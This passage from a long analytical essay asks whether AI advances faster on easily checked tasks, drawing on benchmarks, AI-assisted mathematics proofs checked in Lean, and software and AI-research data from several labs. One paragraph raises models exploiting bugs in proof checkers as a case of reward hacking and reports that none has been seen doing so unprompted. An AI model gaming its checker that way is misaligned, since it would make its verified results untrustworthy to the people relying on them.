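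GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Several generations of models have come out since then, and Brand and Burnham already considered GDPval the closest of the three to its limit, so it probably can't distinguish well between the newest models. It has also become slightly easier over time, because about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has now passed and a model with web access can look up what happened. One such task calls for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025.

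People judge both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index by comparing AI work with human work, so the lack of an automatic check can't explain why AI did so well on the first and so badly on the second. The freelance projects are if anything easier to judge, because the index includes only work that a client can assess by looking or listening. But the projects take four times as long as GDPval tasks, and models are generally weaker with images, video and 3D objects than with text. Some of the agents also had to use less capable substitutes for standard programs such as Photoshop, which do not run on their Linux desktop.

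The successes on the Remote Labor Index are surprising too. According to Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, agents mostly succeeded at creative projects such as sound effects and logos, along with some reports. In one failed project, a client supplied a picture of a ring and asked for a different cut of diamond. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new images of rings that did not match each other. Anyone can see whether two pictures show the same ring, but the appeal of a logo is a matter of taste, so in these examples AI did better on the work that is harder to check.

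Newer tests have lower scores because their designers set out to make them hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced tasks in 11 lucrative fields, including law, chip design and biology, on which the best model scored 12% in early November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place later that month, but rates it as bad at software engineering, one of the easiest of the 11 fields to check. On another recent test, with 130 tasks from 35 occupations, the best of 36 models met 45.9% of the requirements. Scores on tests of professional work range from 4% to 74% and mostly reflect which tasks the testers picked, so comparing scores across tests can't show how far hard-to-verify work lags.

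### Disagreement among graders

Human graders are also inconsistent. The economics newsletter Justified Posteriors notes that GDPval's experts agreed only about 70% of the time on which piece of work was better. If we ignore ties and assume that one piece really is better and that experts err independently, 70% agreement means each expert picks the better piece about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. Scores on such a test will level off well below 100% even if models keep improving, and people could easily mistake this for a limit on what AI can do.

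Some of the disagreement is presumably a real difference in taste, and in those cases neither piece is better. The blind comparison of short stories described in the section on transfer had this problem in an extreme form. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst work is. Justified Posteriors reports that 2.7% of the AI's losses on GDPval involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, and a win rate counts these the same as narrow losses.

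Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how GDPval's experts made their choices, including whether they judged the work as a paying customer would or by its appearance. This matters more as AI work improves. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gives an early user's opinion that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are therefore harder to describe. A grader needs more time and expertise to find such faults, and a hurried grader will miss them and score the model too highly.

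Testers also decide which work to leave out. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on 322 real jobs, each with 5 to 20 acceptance criteria written by expert freelancers. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that Upwork used only fixed-price jobs with a clear scope, and excluded open-ended and complex work that it thought the agents had no reasonable chance of completing. Upwork says the excluded work is the vast majority of the work on its platform.

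## Field evidence from mathematics

Mathematics should fit the verifiability thesis better than any other science, because checking a proof takes no experiment and a program can now check many proofs from start to finish. If checkability speeds up progress, AI should have advanced quickly in mathematics as a whole, and most quickly in the parts that someone can check. Comparing the parts is a better test than measuring overall progress, because the same models attempt them all.

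### Three ways to check a proof

The simplest check covers only the final answer. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives a sample question from MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. The question asks for which values of $p$ a given condition holds for every $q > 0$.

$$\frac{3(pq^2+p^2q+3q^2+3pq)}{p+q} > 2p^2q$$

The answer key gives $[0, 3)$, meaning every value from 0 up to but not including 3. The fraction simplifies to $3q(p+3)$, which suggests that any $p$ between −1.5 and 3 works. But if $p$ is negative, the original fraction is undefined when $q = -p$, so negative values are excluded. This is the only subtle step in the problem. An answer key checks only the final answer and can't grade a proof, so a model that assumes $p$ can't be negative earns the same reward as one that explains why.

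A proof checker examines every step of a proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, which must accept each proof, and that users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers. A lucky guess doesn't pass, so the score is much more reliable than one from an answer key. The scoring is also stricter, because a proof with one gap fails just as a completely wrong one does, and the model has to spell out details that it could leave out of a journal article.

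A human reader can give a proof partial credit, point out gaps and judge whether the argument is interesting, but may take a very long time. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it online in November 2026. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that they had found with the help of AI models. Developers can't train a model on verdicts that take months, which is one reason DeepSeek trained models to criticise proofs.

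One weakness of Lean is that the formal proof may not match the argument that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with the result does not match the written one. The theorem can still be true and the Lean proof valid, but then the Lean check is no evidence that the written argument is correct.

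Models could also look for bugs in the checker, which would be a clear case of reward hacking. Breitner reports that the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. But he has not seen any AI agent try to exploit one without being asked.

### From school competitions to open problems

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, LessWrong, 2026). The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and people graded them, so this success already went beyond tasks that a program can grade.

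AI's research results that year were more modest and easier to check. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. One of the mathematicians said an expert in the right area might have found any one of the improvements with a few months of work.

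The results of 2026 are far more important, and they vary a lot in how easy they are to check.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the *unit distance conjecture*, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. Because the conjecture is about growth, disproving it requires an infinite family of arrangements and an argument that covers all of them, so a program could not settle it by counting pairs. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* counts the conjecture among the problems that AI has solved autonomously.

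A counterexample to the *Jacobian conjecture*, found in July by someone using Anthropic's model Fable, is much closer to the ideal of an answer that is hard to find and easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. For this map it equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, from $(x, y)$ to $(x, y - x^2)$, undoes the first. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial map undoes the original. A polynomial map disproves this if its determinant is such a constant and it sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this counterexample, in three dimensions, takes very little time to verify. But he also thought it "highly unlikely"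 that brute force had found it, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

The proofs of *VP ≠ VNP*, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November, are at the other extreme. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and compares two numbers that one can calculate from a square grid of entries. For a grid with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For an $n \times n$ grid, a circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the determinant in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of $n$. The conjecture says that no such circuit exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum circuit sizes that the two companies' models proved:

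$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})} \qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Since $n^k$ equals $e^{k \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually overtakes $k \log n$ however large $k$ is, both bounds outgrow every fixed power. The best known circuits need about $2^n$ steps, so a large gap remains. Testing circuits could not have confirmed either bound, because each covers every possible circuit. The only way to confirm them is to check the argument, and both companies supplied versions in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem, for now, the most important result of the year in the field.

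### The Riemann hypothesis in three steps

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis took only a few months. The hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie on the central line of a vertical strip. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*. Alpöge's proof followed on 20 November.

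The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory is sound.

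This took about a day, compared with the months one reader had spent on Masullo's 940 pages. But the Riemann hypothesis was unusually convenient because its formal statement already existed. For most conjectures, someone has to write one, and a mathematician has to confirm that it matches the intended meaning. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this check for its Lean proofs.

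The role of human guidance is less certain. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the approach by analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude did much of the technical work beyond his expertise. In August, a bare request to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis had failed. This could mean that an expert still had to choose the direction, but Anthropic's models may also have improved in the meantime, and one success isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

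### How many of the results were easy to check?

Several of AI's first famous results in 2026 were counterexamples. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more from late July, to conjectures that were 30 and 153 years old. So it was reasonable to suspect that AI succeeds mainly where someone can check an answer quickly.

djbinder tested this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times the record. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

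Counterexamples are slightly less common among AI's results than among people's. If AI depended on answers that are trivial to check, counterexamples should be more common among its results. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372, or 21%). Some problems are probably on both lists, so this support is not fully independent. Counterexamples are also an imperfect proxy for answers that are easy to check, as the unit distance result shows.

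This counts against a narrow version of the thesis but not the general one. A long proof is far harder to check than a counterexample, but Lean can check it much faster and more reliably than anyone can judge a business plan. The ranking includes only problems that mathematicians have stated clearly enough for others to cite, so it provides little evidence about the parts of mathematics that come before a clear question or after a correct proof.

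The October release is the best evidence of how AI performs when the question is clear. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. The model produced no results on some 3,600 other problems, so a clear statement and a way to check the answer do not guarantee that AI can solve a problem.

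Only 42% of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the argument. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level. Models may well have learned to prove theorems partly from automatic checks in training, but they can evidently also do so where no complete automatic check exists.

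### What a proof checker cannot score

Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid, can break down in finite time. Next is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its strategy is broadly clear, but the paper needs more work. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. All three have Lean versions, so they differ much more in how well a person can understand them than in how well a computer can check them.

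OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes her complaints that the proof cites earlier work without explaining why it applies, and that nobody could read the proof without AI help. This result also has a Lean proof.

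She also asked GPT-6 Astra to state two key properties of the construction, and it did, combining claims from all over the paper. A model that can do this when asked could presumably have written a better paper. Some AI proofs are already elegant. The number theorist Jared Lichtman described GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one of Erdős's problems as coming from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. So bad exposition may partly reflect what the laboratories rewarded or asked for.

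People still do much of this work. According to a post by Tao (2026), Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster spent weeks reworking AI arguments about fluid equations into an acceptable form. Tao found it a "refreshing change" to hear the key ideas from Buckmaster by phone. *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against a problem-solving event at Caltech, objects that AI companies leave mathematicians to verify and explain results without pay or credit.

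Developers could make some of this work checkable by rewarding a model for shortening the Riemann proof, since a program can count lines and Lean can confirm that the proof remains valid. A shorter proof may not be clearer, but it would at least give people less to explain, and Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. Torres puts the full write-up in ordinary mathematical language at more than 250,000 pages, which is four times the length Romero reported.

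Judging which problems matter is harder to score. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but that most of them teach mathematicians nothing. Good problems are scarce, and Tao worries that AI is using them up. A difficult problem isn't necessarily important, either. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of Erdős's problems stand alone, so solving one may have no wider consequences.

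Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved problems includes a problem only if a program can verify a proposed solution. But no program can rate how significant a problem is, so the benchmark relies on mathematicians' opinions for that, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

People also posed the famous problems that AI solved. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the new way of working, in which someone finds a problem that a respected mathematician thought worth publicising, pastes it into a model, adds some encouragement and waits an hour or two. The model gets both a precise question and an expert's opinion that the answer is worth having. The great successes of 2026 are therefore almost no evidence that models are good at asking questions, though they don't show that models are bad at it either, because the companies mostly publicised answers.

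The evidence on new ideas is more favourable to AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's October solutions "deeply creative". Both used Sauer's own trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, on problems he thought could hardly be less related. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new code, which she called "alien craziness". But Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the originality of OpenAI's October proof about the Riemann zeros. That proof combines two existing methods with a new technique.

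In all these cases, the model invented or borrowed a tool to solve a problem someone had given it. Building a theory means finding definitions that make many problems easier, including problems nobody has posed yet. Anderson says mathematicians find the right definitions by working through examples and learning why their guesses fail. It can take years to find out whether a definition is good, so the results of 2026 are too recent to show whether AI has built a lasting theory.

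Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) worried that AI could even slow this process down. The Navier–Stokes problem matters mainly for the ideas people expected to develop while solving it, since engineers already simulate fluids well. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 October results if they understood them, but he acknowledges that people might leave the understanding to AI as well.

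The pattern within mathematics roughly fits the thesis. AI has advanced extraordinarily fast at proving stated theorems, which can be checked automatically, and its record is weaker or unknown on tasks without such a check. But the laboratories' priorities could produce the same pattern. The open letter accuses them of treating mathematics as advertising and racing to be first to prove famous conjectures. If so, they had far more reason to train models to find proofs than to explain them, which is Karpathy's second factor. A laboratory could help separate the two causes by putting the same effort into training models to explain proofs, with mathematicians grading the results. If the explanations then improved as fast as the proofs have, the lack of an automatic check would not have been the main obstacle.

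## Field evidence from software and AI research

Some of a programmer's work is easy to check and some is hard. A computer can test a new program in minutes, but it may take years of changes to show whether the design was good. AI research has the same mixture, from making code run faster to deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing. If checkability drives progress, AI should improve faster on the easily checked parts of these jobs than on the rest, even with the same models and employers.

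### Months of work on easily checked software

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described such a split in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He set AI agents to work on two software projects on the scale of 3 to 30 person-years, with results that were easy and cheap to check. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and which measurements to use. After that, he mostly reminded the agents of their priorities and told them to keep going when they stopped too early.

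Greenblatt estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program came close to beating a commercial rival in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. The code was low quality. Greenblatt did not name the projects, so outsiders can't check the estimate, but there are similar public examples. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than one would expect from the agents' measured time horizons.

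Greenblatt guessed that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, given a budget similar to the cost of human labour. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He had expected about 4. The horizon for 90% success is much shorter, because agents do very well on some large tasks and fail on others.

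METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so automatic scoring can't explain a 20-fold gap. Greenblatt attributes the gap to the agent's ability to check its own work on the large projects. The agent writes a set of tests, or several agents write separate sets, and it then revises the program until the tests pass. Later tests usually expose mistakes, so errors don't accumulate. The method works less well for software that is hard to build through small corrections, such as systems that run many processes at once.

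### Checks during training and checks during work

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels. The examples in this table are illustrations, not his.

| Task | Developers can score it for training | The agent can check it while working | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software | Yes | Yes | Reproducing the behaviour of an existing program |
| Scored from outside | Yes | Not easily | A question whose answer key only the developer has |
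| Harder to check | Not easily | Not easily | Choosing a research direction |

He thinks AI performance drops much more from easily checked software to tasks scored from outside than from those tasks to harder-to-check work. Developers can train a model on tasks with a hidden answer key as well as on tasks with visible tests. So if the largest drop occurs where the agent can no longer check its own work, a good part of AI's advantage on checkable work comes from checks during the work, not from rewards during training.

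His other estimates roughly fit this ordering. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he estimates that the time horizon is only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. At the pace of 2025, when horizons doubled about every three and a half months, a 20-fold gap equals about 15 months of progress, and a two- or threefold gap equals three to six months. But METR's tasks are an imperfect stand-in for the middle level. Greenblatt attributes part of the 20-fold gap to the kinds of task that remain unsolved in METR's set, many of which are not typical software engineering. Easily checked software also has the advantage of being both the easiest work to train on and the easiest for an agent to correct. The hierarchy is an informed impression from someone who has spent a lot of time running agents, and nobody has yet tested it by giving agents the same tasks with and without access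 to the checks.

Greenblatt's own results show that ease of checking alone doesn't explain how much progress AI makes on a task. He gave the agents a hard AI research task that was also easy and cheap to check: improving something that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had a reliable score to improve, but they had few good ideas, chose badly among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The lack of remaining easy gains probably hurt them as well. Still, agents with a good check made months' worth of progress on one kind of task and only days' worth on the kind that needed ideas.

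According to Greenblatt, most research at AI companies can't be checked cheaply, because either the experiments are expensive or someone has to use judgement to set them up and interpret them. The exceptions include turning a precise specification into faster code, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic tests each new model on the part of research that is easiest to check. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, and would presumably get further with more time.

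Those figures imply that the speedup doubled roughly every 11 or 12 weeks. That rate does not measure the growth of AI's research ability, since the gains from two or three good optimisations can multiply to produce a very large speedup. Still, few, if any, other improvements in Anthropic's data are faster, and the task has all the features that the verifiability thesis links to rapid progress: a fixed goal, a measurable running time and a correctness test.

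In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open research problem with a measurable score. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

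The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and created the scoring system. The score made the problem suitable for agents but did not measure everything researchers wanted from a solution. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at ordinary work. In the most open-ended coding sessions, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's essay that progress extends beyond well-specified tasks, but open-ended tasks can still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it traced the problem to a single debugging flag, then reproduced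 the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. Nobody knew the answer in advance, but Claude could test each guess by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

The success rate also depends on a Claude model, which reads each session and decides whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. It can't count faults that the engineer never noticed, so a bad design that works today would look like a success. Anthropic relies on staff opinion to assess code quality, and that opinion is divided. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

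### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI's data cover a wider range of research work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents working under human direction could now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote.

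A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents succeed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differed by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models and serve them to users.

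On a simple reading of the thesis, the two numbers should be the other way round, because serving code is easier to check than a training curve. The code either returns the right outputs or doesn't, and its speed is easy to measure, much as in Anthropic's optimisation test. Deciding whether an odd bump in a training curve is a real problem takes judgement, and the answer may not be clear until days later.

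A defender of the thesis could reply that serving code is hard to check properly, because it has to work on many machines under real traffic. Greenblatt makes a similar point about large training runs, where testing an optimisation may require an expensive experiment. This is fair, but it relies on a feature of the task that few people would have mentioned before seeing the result. The way to test the thesis on these data would be to rate OpenAI's task types for checkability in advance, which nobody seems to have done.

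The two success rates may also measure different things. Most training runs presumably have no serious problem most of the time. If four checks in five should find nothing wrong, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 80% of the time, while an agent that wrote no working code would always fail. The tasks probably also differ in difficulty and in how much an agent has to know about OpenAI's systems. I don't put much weight on this comparison for or against the thesis.

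A separate OpenAI project shows that AI agents can find the cause of a measurable problem far more often than they contribute to a finished fix. Its Codex coding agents investigated changes that had made ChatGPT slower. According to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026), they carried out more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the cause in more than 600. About 400 of those led to a proposed fix. About 50 of the fixes that OpenAI eventually shipped matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and engineers shipped about 15 exactly as Codex had written them.

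Engineers used fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes unchanged, even though speed is among the easiest properties of software to measure. A fix also has to be safe, fit the rest of the system and be worth maintaining. Some good fixes may have gone unused because engineers preferred another solution or did not get round to them. Even so, the agents were more useful for finding causes than for producing finished fixes.

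### What company data can show

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as they learn what agents do well. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks rise from 5% to 43% of those assigned, its overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agent. This example is extreme, and changes in task choice can also lower the success rate, because people give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

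Another problem is more specific to the verifiability thesis. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success on tasks whose outcome could be determined, and left out the rest. The omitted tasks are likely to include much of the work that is hard to verify. A company can therefore report rising success across its research tasks while giving very little evidence about the hard-to-verify ones.

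Real work appears to be harder for agents than benchmarks are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the two using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates of this length based on METR's benchmark were 33 times those implied by OpenAI's internal data for comparable models, and 41 times those implied by Google's. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks' bias towards easily scored work.

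That gap is much larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three, but Greenblatt compared horizons at 50% success, and did so earlier in the year. The threshold matters a great deal. A curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it is not very high even on short ones.

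One reason could be that some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's METR-based figures are also extrapolated from general benchmark scores, not measured directly. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided in a real job, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from checkability.

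Outsiders can rarely examine the underlying records. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic did not redact the main conclusion. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

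The pace of AI research could double without AI having good research judgement. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires such judgement, people who hand over the coding and experiments to it can each direct far more work. Progress in AI research as a whole is therefore a poor measure of AI's progress on the hard-to-verify parts of that research.

### Is research taste improving?

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and results deserve effort. Greenblatt found it to be the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. Agents could complete parts that would take a person from a day to a few weeks, but they made poor choices and overrated weak results. He partly made up for this by having them work much more thoroughly than a person would, which included doing many low-value tasks.

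He also thought that taste was improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. His tentative explanation is that a model gets taste either from pretraining or from RL in the same domain, and that taste doesn't carry over well between domains. Where there has been little RL, taste would then improve only as fast as pretraining, which he guesses is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. Taste in those domains would not just start at a lower level but also improve more slowly, as the verifiability thesis predicts.

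Anthropic tried to measure one part of taste using real research sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a step that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It chose the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

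These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so its test doesn't measure how often Claude would go wrong where the researcher was right. If a researcher got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a model that avoided 64 of those mistakes but got 15% of the other 900 decisions wrong would make more mistakes overall, because it would add 135 new ones.

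The change over time is more useful, because every model was tested on the same kind of moment. But with 129 cases, a rise of 13 points has a margin of error of about 12 if the two results are treated as independent samples. The judging is also a problem, because the judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to predict the outcome of the model's. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better human work. Claude, as the judge, may likewise favour plans like its own, so newer models could gain on this test partly by writing more like Claude.

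In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added judgement-heavy tasks to METR's evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

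METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to adopt.

In Anthropic's supervision project, Claude agents designed successful experiments when they had a score to raise, whereas even Opus 5.5 was only just acceptable at inventing a test that researchers would want. This contrast fits the verifiability thesis better than OpenAI's figures do. It also suggests that "research taste" covers several skills, some of which may be much easier for a model once someone has defined what counts as a good result.

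Todd (2026) writes in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities but is probably still improving fast. METR's ratings don't show how much more slowly, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

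## Other explanations for uneven capabilities

Mathematics and software are easy to check, but they also have other advantages. People have written down a great deal of both, AI companies strongly want models that are good at them, and much of the work splits into small parts. The most useful evidence comes from tasks where these explanations and the verifiability thesis imply different results, such as tasks that are easy to check but that AI did poorly for a long time.

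### Data and the laboratories' priorities

If data drive progress, AI should do best at work that leaves a written record. The web is full of code and discussions of what went wrong with it. It contains much less about how a nurse senses that a patient is getting worse, because people seldom write that down. This explanation doesn't depend on a verifier, since models learn during pretraining from text that nobody has scored.

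Karpathy's chess example supports it, because chess was as easy to check before GPT-4 as after. The evidence is second-hand, though, since he says in *Andrej Karpathy: From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), a transcript of the April talk, that he read about the added chess data on the internet.

The supply of training data also depends partly on whether results can be checked. A program can play millions of chess games and record who won, and a proof checker can pick out the valid proofs from a model's attempts. Developers can then train on the results. This lets them generate much of the data they lack in checkable domains, but not in nursing.

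The effect of laboratories' priorities is hard to separate from that of verifiability, because code is both easy to score and profitable. Karpathy has contrasted OpenAI's paid coding model, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour, with ChatGPT's voice mode, which gets simple questions wrong. Conversation is harder to score than code, so the verifiability thesis predicts that voice mode would be worse. But Willison points out that voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, so at least part of the gap came from OpenAI's decision not to update it.

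If laboratories' priorities matter most, models will lag on some checkable tasks only because no laboratory has worked on them, and will improve quickly once one does. Karpathy told the founders in his audience that valuable tasks of this kind still existed and that they could train models on them themselves, though he declined to name one.

### Work that splits into parts

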